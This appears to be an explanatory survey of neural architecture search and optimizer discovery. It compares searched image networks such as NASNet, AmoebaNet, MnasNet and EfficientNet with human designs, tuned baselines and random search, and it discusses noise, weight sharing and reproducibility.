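# What neural architecture search and automated optimizer discovery have found

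## How an automated search works and how its yield is measured

In neural architecture search, a program proposes layouts for a neural network, trains and scores them, and keeps the best. Automated optimizer discovery applies the same method to the rule that adjusts a network during training. Researchers have evolved neural networks with genetic algorithms since the late 1980s, but the subject became mainstream only after *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016). In that work, a program at Google Brain trained 12,800 candidate image classifiers and found one that roughly matched the best human designs of the day. Other groups have since searched for activation functions, optimizers and whole learning algorithms. How much these searches have added to what people design by hand depends heavily on how one measures it.

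### Networks, optimizers and training runs

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, most of which use adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer combines its input with some of the weights, applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) and passes on the results. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the image as a list of numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for each kind of object the image might show. The architecture is the number of layers, the operation each one performs, how wide it is and where its input comes from. In the simplest networks, each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. Many designs add skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer to a later one.

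A training run sets a network's weights. It starts from random values, feeds in a batch of examples, and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the answers were. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest one is w ← w − η·g, where w is a weight, g its gradient and η the learning rate. AdamW, a human-designed optimizer, was long the default for transformers, the networks behind current language models. It also keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square, and shrinks the weights a little at every step.

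People choose the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training begins. After training, they score the network on examples it did not train on, using a validation set to choose between candidates and a test set for the final score. Runs of the same code with different random seeds usually score differently, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. This variation causes many of the problems described below.

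### The three parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018), a survey of the early work, splits every method into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance.

The search space is the set of all candidates the program can propose, and people define it. In Zoph and Le's image experiments, each layer had 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide over the image. The height and width of a layer's filters could each be 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels. That makes 64 options per layer and about 10^27 different fifteen-layer networks, before counting skip connections. Later searches shrank the problem by looking only for a cell, a small block of operations that a fixed outline repeats. Elsken and colleagues count 40 separate choices in the popular NASNet cell space, which came from a second architecture search at Google.

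A narrow search space makes good candidates easier to find but limits what the search can find. If every candidate is a stack of familiar operations, the best one will be too. For this reason, Elsken and colleagues thought a search was unlikely to beat existing image classification designs by much.

The search strategy is the rule that picks the next candidate to try. The third part, scoring, uses most of the computation. Training every candidate in full takes thousands of GPU-days (one graphics processor working for one day), so most searches score candidates on a proxy task: a smaller network, less data, or fewer epochs (passes through the training data). In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) trained each small candidate for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny labelled photographs. They then enlarged the best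 20 from each search and trained them for 600 epochs.

A proxy that understates every score is still useful if it ranks the candidates correctly, but often it doesn't. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) followed four searched designs for a language model through a long training run. The design ranked last after 300 epochs was second after 3,600, and one of the two that had tied for second was last. The four were within 0.2 points of each other at 300 epochs, so the early scores barely distinguished them. A long search can also produce candidates that keep improving on the proxy while getting worse on larger tasks, which researchers call meta-overfitting.

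Weight sharing reduces the compute needed much further, to a few GPU-days rather than thousands. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate, then scores each candidate with the weights it inherits, without training it separately. But Elsken and colleagues found it unclear whether these scores track the true ones. If the search visits some designs more often early on, the shared weights also come to suit those designs, which can reinforce the bias. A later survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), therefore treats strategy and scoring as inseparable in such methods.

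### Random search, reinforcement learning and regularized evolution

Random search makes every design choice at random, trains and scores each candidate, and returns the best one. No trial depends on any other, so a hundred machines can work at once, a crash loses only one trial, and the researcher can stop or extend the search at any point. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, proposed it as the natural baseline for cleverer methods. Early stopping makes random search much stronger because the same compute covers many more candidates. In Li and Talwalkar's version, every candidate trains for one epoch, the best quarter train for four times as long, the best quarter of those for four times as long again, and so on up to 300 epochs.

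Reinforcement learning replaces the lottery with a second neural network, the controller, which writes out a design one choice at a time: filter height, filter width, number of filters, then the next layer. In Zoph and Le's search the program built that design, trained it for 50 epochs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. The controller's reward R was the best accuracy of the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing stretches the top of the scale: the step from 90% to 95% accuracy becomes a step from 0.73 to 0.86. After a batch of m designs, the program moved the controller's weights along

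(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | aₜ₋₁, …, a₁) · (Rₖ − b)

where aₜ is the t-th choice in a design, P the probability that the controller gave it, Rₖ the reward of design k, and b a moving average of earlier accuracies. Choices in designs that beat the recent average become more probable, and choices in the others less so. The controller never gets any information about why a design was good, only one number per finished network. Elsken and colleagues therefore regard the whole procedure as closer to a slot-machine problem, with one pull per design, than to a sequence of decisions.

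Regularized evolution needs no second network. Real and colleagues ran it as follows.

1. Fill a population with 100 random architectures, training and scoring each one.
2. Draw 25 members at random and take the most accurate of them as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and change one thing in a cell, either where an operation gets its input or which operation it is. (One time in twenty, change nothing.)
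4. Train and score the child and add it to the population.
5. Discard the oldest member, however good it is, and return to step 2.

After 20,000 models, the program returned the most accurate one it had trained. It discarded the oldest model in the population each cycle, whereas older evolutionary methods discard the worst model in the sample. With these settings, the best model in the population gets into the sample of 25, and so becomes the parent, in about 22% of cycles. Under the older rule, a model that scored well by luck could keep being chosen as a parent at that rate for the entire search. Under the age rule, it is gone after 100 cycles, and its design survives only if copies of it train well again from scratch. Real and colleagues conjectured that this is why discarding the oldest model works better. They supported the conjecture with an artificial search space in which noise was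 the only difficulty, where discarding the oldest also did better.

Evolution has been described as "random search plus selection". This fits its results as well as its procedure, since in published comparisons both evolution and reinforcement learning do only slightly better than random search.

### Yield and the choice of baseline

The yield of a search is its improvement over the best baseline that had equal tuning and compute, together with whether anyone adopted the result. The improvement can be expressed as accuracy at equal compute or as the compute needed for equal accuracy, and the two can give very different impressions of the same finding. NASNet-A, the product of the earlier Google search, had a test error of 3.41% on CIFAR-10 with 3.3 million weights. AmoebaNet-A, which Real and colleagues evolved in the same search space, reached 3.34% with 3.2 million weights and 3.40% with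 2.6 million. At about the same size, AmoebaNet-A's error is 0.07 percentage points lower, hardly more than the ±0.06 they report for it. At about the same error, it is about a fifth smaller. Size is only a proxy for compute here, though in their tests the number of arithmetic operations behaved much like it. Near the highest accuracy a dataset allows, a small gain in accuracy takes a lot of compute, so the compute comparison nearly always sounds better.

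A search also uses compute, and a fair comparison gives the baseline the same amount for tuning. Zoph and Le ran an extra search over learning rate, weight decay and other settings for their best image network, then compared it with error rates that other groups had published for their own networks. This was not improper, but part of a gain measured this way may come from the extra tuning. Elsken and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 a better learning-rate schedule or better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) may affect the score more than the architecture does.

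Adoption is a cruder measure, but it is useful because outsiders who take up a method try it on their own problems with their own settings. Availability is weaker evidence. Zoph and Le added their searched recurrent cell to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, which made it easy to use but didn't show that anyone used it. A lack of adoption is also ambiguous, because people stay with a familiar method whose settings they know even when a slightly better one exists.

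The first part of the definition depends on the baseline, as results that Li and Talwalkar collected for Penn Treebank, a small body of English text, show. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. ENAS, a weight-sharing search, had a published perplexity of 56.3. An LSTM, the standard human-designed recurrent network, scored 57.3 with its published settings, one point worse than ENAS, but also reached 56.3 after 13 GPU-days of automatic tuning. Random search with early stopping, over a comparable search space, reached 56.4. When another group used its own code to train the architecture that ENAS had found, the architecture scored 58.6, worse than the LSTM with either settings.

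Comparing a search's result with an untuned human design mostly shows how much tuning the human design lacked. Comparing it with a tuned one shows whether the search space and strategy together beat a person with the same resources. Comparing it with random search over the same space isolates the effect of the search strategy. If random search does as well, any gain is due to the people who designed the space.

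### Sixty draws, seven hundred changes

Random search is a hard baseline to beat because its chance of success depends on the share of good candidates in the space, not on its size. If a share p of the space is good enough, the chance that T independent draws include at least one good candidate is 1 − (1 − p)^T, a formula that Bergstra and Bengio used for targets filling 1% of a space. Sixty draws therefore have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including one of the best 5%, whether the space holds a thousand designs or the roughly 6 × 10^16 in Zoph and Le's space of recurrent cells. For the best 1%, the same chance takes about 300 draws. Zoph and Le's controller tried 12,800 image networks, and that many random draws would have a 95% chance of including one of the best 1 in 4,000. A clever strategy is worth using only if it does better than that.

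The formula also helps identify weak baselines. Li and Talwalkar note that one well-known method was compared with a single random architecture and another with eight, although the second method used enough compute for more than 300. Eight random draws have only a one-in-three chance of including one of the best 5% of architectures.

This argument is limited because the best 5% of a poor space is still poor, and because sixty draws will probably miss a good region that is tiny. For example, when Bergstra and Bengio compared 128 random trials with careful hand-guided tuning of a model with up to 32 hyperparameters, random search did worse on three of eight datasets, matched hand-guided tuning on four and did better on one. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) derives a law for how the best scores of a random search improve with more draws, with a separate term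 for the variance due to seeds. Researchers can use this law to estimate from a finished search how much a longer one would help.

The formula assumes that the search can identify a good candidate when it draws one, but noisy scores can prevent this. Suppose a search tries 700 changes to a training program, all of them worthless, and scores are normally distributed across seeds. On average, the best of the 700 will still look about 3.1 standard deviations better than the baseline. A single worthless change would score that well only about once in a thousand tries, but the search makes 700. Noise also hides real gains. If one of the 700 changes were a true improvement of one standard deviation and the rest were worthless, it would score highest only about 2% of the time.

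VentureBeat reported that an AI agent run by the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a training script in two days and found roughly 20 that helped. Those 20 reportedly also helped on larger models, which is a kind of retest and some evidence that the improvements are real.

The remedy is to rerun the winner on fresh seeds and discard the score that got it selected. The average of ten new runs has a standard error of about a third of a standard deviation, so a worthless change that looked like a gain of 3.1 standard deviations will nearly always fall back to within 0.7 of the baseline. The result of a whole search is also noisy. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their best search with new seeds, its final perplexity went from 55.5 to 56.5, a difference as large as the one between the published LSTM and the tuned one.

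Lucky results do more harm in searches that build on their own winners, because each lucky winner becomes the standard for the next comparison. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of AI agents running long experiments, calls this "champion pollution". There, a gain of less than two standard deviations counts only if a run with a second seed confirms it, while larger gains are accepted without a second run. This rule seems too lenient, because about 16 of 700 worthless changes would clear two standard deviations on the first try against a fixed baseline.

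Even a careful rerun tests only the winning program, and other programs written for the same idea may score lower. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write several independent programs for the same idea on 31 classification tasks, then compared the selected program with fresh ones. The selected program scored about 0.4 accuracy points higher, with wide error bars. In the runs by autonomous agents, most of that difference depended on one task. Among programs that followed the idea faithfully, dropping that task cut the difference from 0.33 points to 0.01.

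## Searches for image-recognition networks

Image classification gave architecture search its first large test, because people had competed on the same datasets for years and had produced many strong designs to compare against. Researchers report test error on CIFAR-10 and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first guess is right. Researchers also report the number of weights in a network and the number of multiply-and-add operations it performs per image ("operations" below).

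### From whole networks to cells

Zoph and Le let the controller choose the filters and skip connections of every layer. The first version produced a 15-layer network with 4.2 million weights and an error of 5.50%. In their comparison table, a DenseNet, a human design from the same year with very dense skip connections, reached 5.24% with 1.0 million weights. The error rose to 6.01% when the controller could also choose strides (how far a filter moves between positions). In the third version, the researchers placed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at fixed depths and had the controller design the rest in blocks of three layers. That network had 39 layers, 7.1 million weights and an error of 4.47%, compared with 4.10% for a DenseNet with 7.0 million weights.

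The best-known result, an error rate of 3.65%, came after Zoph and Le added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which brought the network to 37.4 million weights. It beat a DenseNet with 27.2 million weights (3.74%) and ran 1.05 times as fast. A newer DenseNet did better than both, with an error rate of 3.46% and 25.6 million weights. Zoph and Le call this an inexact comparison because the newer DenseNet saves weights with 1×1 convolutions, which they did not use. Still, for each of their networks, their table lists a human design that is more accurate and no larger. The result impressed people because a program had come so close while starting from little more than a list of filter sizes.

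In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues limited the controller to designing two cells: a normal cell, which keeps the image size, and a reduction cell, which halves the height and width. Each cell has five blocks, and the controller makes five choices for each block: two inputs, an operation for each, and whether to add or concatenate the results. The 13 available operations were already common in published networks. The researchers chose how many times to repeat the cells and how many filters to use. Since a cell does not depend on the size of the image, they could search on CIFAR-10, then stack more copies of the best cells and train them from scratch on ImageNet.

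The largest resulting network, NASNet-A, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 23.8 billion operations. The best published human design reached 81.5% with 32.0 billion. SENet, a human design that was still unpublished, also reached 82.7%, but NASNet-A used 44% fewer operations. On CIFAR-10 with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, the largest NASNet-A had an error of 2.40%, and a human-designed network of about the same size had 2.56%. Without cutout, the human design had the lower error, 2.86% to 2.97%.

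Some of the ImageNet margin also came from a new training technique. Zoph and colleagues found that their cells trained much better when they randomly switched off paths inside the cells, with a probability that rose during training. Real and colleagues used the same technique for AmoebaNet-A and reported that it added 0.3 points on ImageNet.

Regularized evolution in the same kind of cell space produced AmoebaNet-A, which scored 82.8% at NASNet-A's size. Real and colleagues present it as the first evolved network to surpass hand designs, but they left SENet out of their table because its published score came from a different version of the dataset. They then enlarged AmoebaNet-A by hand until they ran out of memory. At 469 million weights it set a record of 83.9%, a gain of 1.1 points with 4.5 times as many operations.

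The cells in the final evolved populations joined more branches at their output than random cells do, by three standard deviations. Training networks with more and fewer branches confirmed that more branches helped. ResNeXt, a network designed by hand, had already shown the same benefit.

### Timing candidates on a phone

A small version of NASNet-A scored 74.0% on ImageNet, while MobileNet, which people designed for phones, scored 70.6% with almost the same number of operations. But a Google team reported in *MnasNet* (2018) that NASNet-A was slower on a Pixel 1 phone, taking 183 milliseconds per image compared with 113 for MobileNet. Operation counts don't predict speed well because they leave out too many details of hardware and software.

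The team therefore put the phone inside the search. Each candidate trained for five epochs on ImageNet and ran on a Pixel 1, and the controller received the reward

accuracy × (latency / T)^−0.07

where latency is the measured time per image and T the target time. The exponent comes from a rule of thumb that doubling the latency buys about 5% more accuracy in relative terms. Since 1.05 × 2^−0.07 is almost exactly 1, two networks that differ by that trade get the same reward. The team searched on ImageNet directly because CIFAR-10 did not work as a proxy task once latency counted.

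They also changed the search space to split a network into blocks. Each block repeats one kind of layer and has its own type of convolution, filter size and number of layers. The numbers of layers and filters could differ only a little from those of MobileNetV2, the leading human design for phones: one layer more or fewer per block, and filter counts at 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times the original. That left about 10^13 networks, all fairly close to a design already known to be good.

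The best-known result, MnasNet-A1, scored 75.2% at 78 milliseconds. MobileNetV2 scored 72.0% at 75 milliseconds, and a widened version scored 74.7% but took 143. The gain over MobileNetV2 is much larger than the gains from cell searches. Part of it comes from squeeze-and-excitation, a human-designed technique from SENet that rescales a layer's channels and is absent from MobileNetV2. With that technique removed from the search space, the search still found a network that scored 74.5% at 77 milliseconds, keeping about 2.5 of the 3.2 points.

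Two further tests show that the gain depended on both the search space, which people had built around MobileNetV2, and the choices made within it. With the new reward but the old cell space, the search found a network with 72.0% accuracy at 100 milliseconds, as accurate as MobileNetV2 and a third slower. MnasNet-A1, found in the new space, mixes several layer types and both 3×3 and 5×5 filters, whereas earlier phone networks used only 3×3 filters. A variant that repeated a single layer type scored only 72.5% at about the same speed. Finding a good mixture by hand would have taken a lot of trial and error, which searches do well.

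The next phone network was a joint product. For the large model in *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), a Google team reused MnasNet-A1, since a repeat of the search gave similar results. They then ran NetAdapt, an algorithm that trims a network step by step:

1. Propose many slightly narrower versions of the current network, each faster by at least 1% of the starting network's latency.
2. Fine-tune each one briefly and estimate its accuracy.
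3. Keep the one with the best ratio of accuracy change to time saved.
4. Repeat until the network meets the target time, then train it from scratch.

People then edited the network that the search had produced. They moved a slow layer near the end of the network to a point after the image has shrunk to a single pixel, which saved 7 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy. They also halved the number of filters in the first layer, which saved 2 more. Neither change was within the search space. In the deeper half of the network, they replaced the standard activation function, ReLU, with a fast approximation of a newer one, which raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

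MobileNetV3-Large matched MnasNet-A1's 75.2% accuracy and took 51 milliseconds instead of 71. MobileNetV2 took 64. These timings are lower than the earlier ones on the same phone model, so timings are only safe to compare within one paper. The two edits to the first and last layers saved 9 of the 20 milliseconds. For the small model, the team ran a new search with a steeper exponent, −0.15, because accuracy changes faster with latency in small networks. The resulting network reached 67.4% accuracy at 15.8 milliseconds, compared with 60.8% at 16.6 milliseconds for a scaled-down MobileNetV2.

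### EfficientNet's base network and its scaling rule

The EfficientNets are the best-known searched image networks, although only the smallest was designed by search. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched the MnasNet space with nearly the same reward, but counted operations instead of milliseconds because they were not targeting a particular device. The resulting network, EfficientNet-B0, scored 77.1% with 0.39 billion operations, compared with 76.0% and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, a widely used human design.

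Tan and Le got the seven larger networks, B1 to B7, by enlarging B0 with a rule they wrote themselves. One can enlarge a network by adding layers (depth), adding filters (width) or feeding it larger images (resolution). Most designers had scaled one of these at a time, and each gives diminishing returns. Tan and Le scaled all three together with a single number φ:

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ, with α·β²·γ² ≈ 2

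Doubling the depth doubles the number of operations, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it. Under the constraint, each increase of φ by 1 therefore roughly doubles the number of operations. A small grid search around B0 gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15.

EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet with 66 million weights, and Tan and Le emphasised that it was 8.4 times smaller than the previous best network. That network was an AmoebaNet that another Google team had enlarged, very wastefully, to 557 million weights, so the comparison is between two designs found by search.

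Tan and Le also applied their rule to networks designed by people, which lets us separate the rule's effect from that of the base network. In the table below, the networks in each row use about the same amount of computation after scaling.

| Base network | Before scaling | Best result from scaling one dimension | Scaling all three | Operations after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 70.6% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 2.2–2.3 billion |
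| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 1.2–1.3 billion |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 78.1% | 78.8% | 16.2–16.7 billion |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 79.1% | 81.1% | 1.8–1.9 billion |

The rule adds 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to the human-designed networks and 2.0 to B0. B0 may gain the most because Tan and Le fitted the rule's three constants to it. The base network seems to matter more than the rule. MobileNetV2 scaled by the rule reaches 77.4% accuracy with 1.3 billion operations, while EfficientNet-B2 reaches 80.1% with 1.0 billion.

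The search does not account for all of that 2.7-point gap. Tan and Le trained the EfficientNets with a newer activation function, with stochastic depth (which skips layers at random during training) and with AutoAugment, a set of image alterations that another Google search had found. They write that their gains come from architecture, scaling and "better training settings that are customized for EfficientNet". The MobileNetV2 row starts from that network's previously published 72.0%, so that network was probably trained without those settings. Measuring how much the training settings contributed required training the older networks with modern settings.

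### Retrained ResNets and simple design rules

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) started from a 200-layer ResNet with 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Better training methods alone raised it to 82.2%. Two small and already popular changes to the architecture, one of them squeeze-and-excitation, brought it to 83.4%, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from training. Barret Zoph, who had started the line of searches, was a co-author. Bello and colleagues also recommended raising the image resolution more slowly than EfficientNet's scaling rule does. Their rescaled ResNets were 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNets of similar accuracy on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

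In *ResNet Strikes Back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained an unmodified ResNet-50 for 600 epochs with a modern recipe and got 80.4% accuracy, compared with 76.0% in Tan and Le's table. EfficientNet-B4, which uses about as many operations, has 82.9%. The modern recipe therefore cuts B4's lead from 6.9 points to 2.5. The 2.5-point figure is uncertain, because 600 epochs is a long run and a newer recipe might also have improved B4.

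Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) asked in *Designing Network Design Spaces* whether a person could extract a simple rule from many random networks. They drew 500 networks at a time from a large space, trained each one briefly, and compared the whole distribution of errors rather than the single best network. Whenever a restriction left the distribution as good or better, they kept it. In this way they narrowed a space of about 10^18 networks to one of about 3 × 10^8, which they named RegNet. Its main rule is that the width of the blocks should grow along a straight line,

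u = w₀ + wₐ·j

where j is the position of the block, and the designer then rounds the widths so that neighbouring blocks share a few common values. With comparable training settings and numbers of operations, RegNets were more accurate than EfficientNets and up to five times as fast on GPUs. EfficientNets kept their lead among the smallest networks. RegNet still depends on a lot of automated sampling, but its product is a formula that a person can apply without running another search.

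The speed results have a common cause. Tan and Le minimised operations, but a network's running time on GPUs and TPUs depends heavily on how much intermediate data it moves through memory. EfficientNets use few operations but produce a lot of intermediate data, so operation count was a poor measure of their speed on the chips most people used.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) took hand design further with ConvNeXt. Liu and colleagues started with ResNet-50, whose accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with a modern training recipe. They then changed one thing at a time, mostly borrowing choices from image transformers, such as larger filters and fewer activation functions, until the network reached 82.0% with 4.5 billion operations. Swin-T, a transformer with the same number of operations, reached 81.3%. EfficientNet-B4, published three years earlier, is still slightly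 more accurate for its number of operations, but ConvNeXt came within a point of it through a short series of changes that other researchers could understand and reuse.

The studies suggest that training recipes produced more than half of searched networks' apparent lead over ResNets at medium and large sizes. Simple rules then closed most of the remaining gap on GPUs and TPUs. No comparable result overturns the lead of searched phone-sized networks. Those searches ran candidates on the target device, and the resulting networks beat MobileNetV2 by about three points of accuracy at similar speed, though none of these studies retrained MobileNetV2 as thoroughly.

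### Searches for particular chips in 2025 and 2026

Networks found by search have remained in use most on phones and smaller devices. Google used search again to design MobileNetV4 (2024), the successor to MobileNetV3. The torchvision library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch offers trained versions of MnasNet, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, though it also offers RegNet and ConvNeXt.

The advantages of a device-specific search over a general one are that it can fit a strict limit on time or memory and can be rerun for a new limit. The MnasNet team tested rerunning the search with a target of 22 milliseconds. Shrinking MobileNetV2 to that speed gave 60.3% accuracy, shrinking MnasNet-A1 gave 64.1%, and two networks from a new search gave 64.9% and 66.0%. Most of the improvement over MobileNetV2 came from the existing MnasNet-A1 design, and the new search added 0.8 to 1.9 points.

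Search results carry over better to chips that are similar to the one used in the search. *Searching for MobileNetV3* reports timings on three generations of Pixel phone, and MobileNetV3-Large, MobileNetV2 and MnasNet-A1 rank in the same order of speed on all three, although the search used only the first generation. A network may also need changes for a new task. For object detection, the team halved the channels in MobileNetV3's last layers, which cut the running time by about 15% with no loss of accuracy. Those layers had been sized for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the detection dataset has 90.

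Recent work concentrates on chits too small for full-size networks. *Deployment-Aligned Low-Precision Neural Architecture Search for Spaceborne Edge AI* (2026), a study of networks for spacecraft, defines the problem as minimising the loss within a limit on resource use. It criticises most earlier hardware-aware searches for training candidates with full-precision numbers and converting the winner to the chip's low-precision arithmetic only afterwards. Such conversion lowered the accuracy of the large MobileNetV3 model by 1.4 points and the small one by 2.5.

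*MARCO* (2025) addresses the same problem with separate reinforcement-learning agents for the architecture and the numerical precision. It reports searches three to four times faster than baselines built on Once-for-All, a weight-sharing method that extracts a smaller network for each device. Its tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the two CIFAR datasets, so they are weak evidence about harder tasks.

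In *Running hardware-aware neural architecture search on embedded devices under 512MB of RAM*, Garavagno, Ragusa and colleagues (2026) ran the search on a small device. Their program designs tiny networks for microcontrollers, the cheap chips in sensors and wearables, and they report state-of-the-art results on a standard test of detecting whether a person is in an image. A home or factory gateway could use it to fit a network to its own data without sending that data to a server. A person could hardly design a network by hand for every installation, so the alternative to the search is an off-the-shelf network more than a human designer.

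An off-the-shelf network can compete strongly with one found by search. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) includes tables for engineers that match existing models to classes of chip, according to whether speed or accuracy matters more. It also lists incompatible operators and fragmented software tools among the main obstacles to deployment. Timing candidates on the real chip during a search exposes these obstacles early, whereas only counting operations may leave them hidden until the network is finished.

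## Comparisons with random search

Papers on architecture search for image models mostly compared their networks with human designs. Few included a strong random search over the same space, because the candidates took so long to train. In 2018, weight sharing reduced the computation enough for academic groups to check the new methods. These groups found that most of the methods did little better than random search, and in some tests no better than a single architecture drawn at random.

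### How ENAS and DARTS share weights

Earlier searches trained each candidate, recorded its score and discarded its weights. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (ENAS), Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) keep the weights and share them between candidates. They treat the whole search space as one large graph, in which each candidate is a different set of active connections. For a recurrent cell with twelve nodes, ENAS stores one weight matrix for each pair of nodes. Two candidates that both send node 2's output to node 5 use the same matrix, so training one also trains part of the other. About 10^15 candidate cells share the 66 matrices.

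1. For one pass through the training data, the controller proposes candidates, and the program updates only the weights that each candidate uses.
2. The program freezes the weights and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps. On images, the reward is a candidate's accuracy on one batch of validation data.
3. The program repeats these two steps many times. The controller then proposes several final candidates, the program scores each one on a single validation batch, and the best one trains again from scratch.

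The search took less than 16 hours on one graphics card. Its CIFAR-10 network had an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for NASNet-A. On Penn Treebank the paper gives a perplexity of 55.8, slightly better than the 56.3 that Li and Talwalkar quote.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller. Each connection in their search network applies all eight candidate operations at once and adds up the results:

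ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

where o(x) is the output of one operation and αₒ is an adjustable number that sets its share of the blend. Because the blend changes smoothly with α, gradient descent can improve the architecture in the same way as it improves the weights. The program alternates between the two, changing α to reduce the validation loss and the weights to reduce the training loss. In the more accurate version, it computes the gradient for α as if the weights had already taken one more training step. At the end, each node keeps its two strongest operations and the program deletes the rest. As *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains, this is also weight sharing, since every possible cell is a part of the search network and uses its weights.

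DARTS reached an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 with 3.3 million weights. Four searches took 4 GPU-days in total, compared with 3,150 for AmoebaNet.

### Why shared weights misrank candidates

With weight sharing, each weight has to suit every candidate that uses it, so no candidate gets the weights it would have had if trained alone. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) lists this among the method's main limitations. Candidates also get unequal amounts of training. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) simulates a narrow layer by switching off the right-hand filters of a wide one. The left-hand filters then train at every step and the right-hand ones only occasionally, which biases the scores unless the search corrects for it. DARTS trains a blend of candidate operations and then deletes most of it, so the cell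 it returns is not the network it trained.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues measured how much weight sharing distorts the ranking of architectures in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They shrank the space of recurrent cells to 32 candidates and trained each one separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours and gave them a reliable ranking. They then ranked the same cells using shared weights and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Over ten runs τ averaged −0.004, so the shared weights were no better than chance at picking the better of two cells. For image cells τ was 0.441 in the smallest space they tested and 0.195 in the largest, where about 60% of pairs were in the right order.

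Noise accounts for part of this. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, fully trained 32 random cells from the DARTS space twice, with different seeds, and the two rankings had a τ of only 0.48. But the search strategies Yu and colleagues tested worked reasonably well once they had good scores. When ENAS was given true accuracies in place of shared-weight scores, the average accuracy of its chosen cells rose from 91.8% to 93.5%. The average for NAO, which trains a network to predict accuracy, rose from 92.6% to 93.1%.

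### Random search on the same budget

Li and Talwalkar tested random search with two low-compute ways of scoring candidates, early stopping and weight sharing without a controller. With weight sharing, the program draws a random candidate for every training batch and updates only the weights that candidate uses. It then scores thousands of random candidates with the shared weights and retrains the best one from scratch. They used the search spaces from DARTS and gave each method about the same compute as DARTS, at most 2 GPU-days on Penn Treebank and about 10 on CIFAR-10.

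| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as run by Liu and colleagues | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Much of the apparent lead of ENAS and DARTS over random search came from a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues trained 24 random architectures in full, at about 4 GPU-hours each. Li and Talwalkar used early stopping to cut the average training time to 19 minutes per architecture, so they could try more than 700.

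"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" claims that early-stopped random search does at least as well as ENAS, but the evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10 than on Penn Treebank. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses random search's best test error from ten training seeds, 2.85%, and the single figure published for ENAS. The average over the ten seeds was 3.03%. However, the random search's network had 2.2 million weights, while the ENAS network had 4.6 million.

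Random search with weight sharing did better still, although the 2.85% in the table is the best of six searches. The worst was 3.00% and the average was 2.92%, a little worse than DARTS. The method also needed tuning. With the settings from DARTS, four trials averaged 3.45%. Several rounds of adjustment, mainly longer training and a larger shared network, brought that down to 3.03%. Li and Talwalkar appear to have chosen between these settings by error on the test set, which would make the result look slightly better than it is.

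Weight sharing with random search may pick its final architecture better than DARTS does. *NATS-Bench* (2020), which extends NAS-Bench-201, a table of small image networks, compares several weight-sharing methods under the same training settings. Methods that drew random candidates and kept the one with the best shared-weight score were more robust than methods that took the operation with the largest learned α.

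Li and Talwalkar also checked whether other people could repeat the searches in 12 papers on new search methods, published at three leading conferences since 2018. Six papers released code for both the search and the final training, one released only the training code, and five released neither. None gave the random seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the results exactly. Ten of the 12 reported only their best architecture, presumably from a single search. Li and Talwalkar suggest that researchers report how many times more compute random search would need to match a new method.

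### A single random architecture as the baseline

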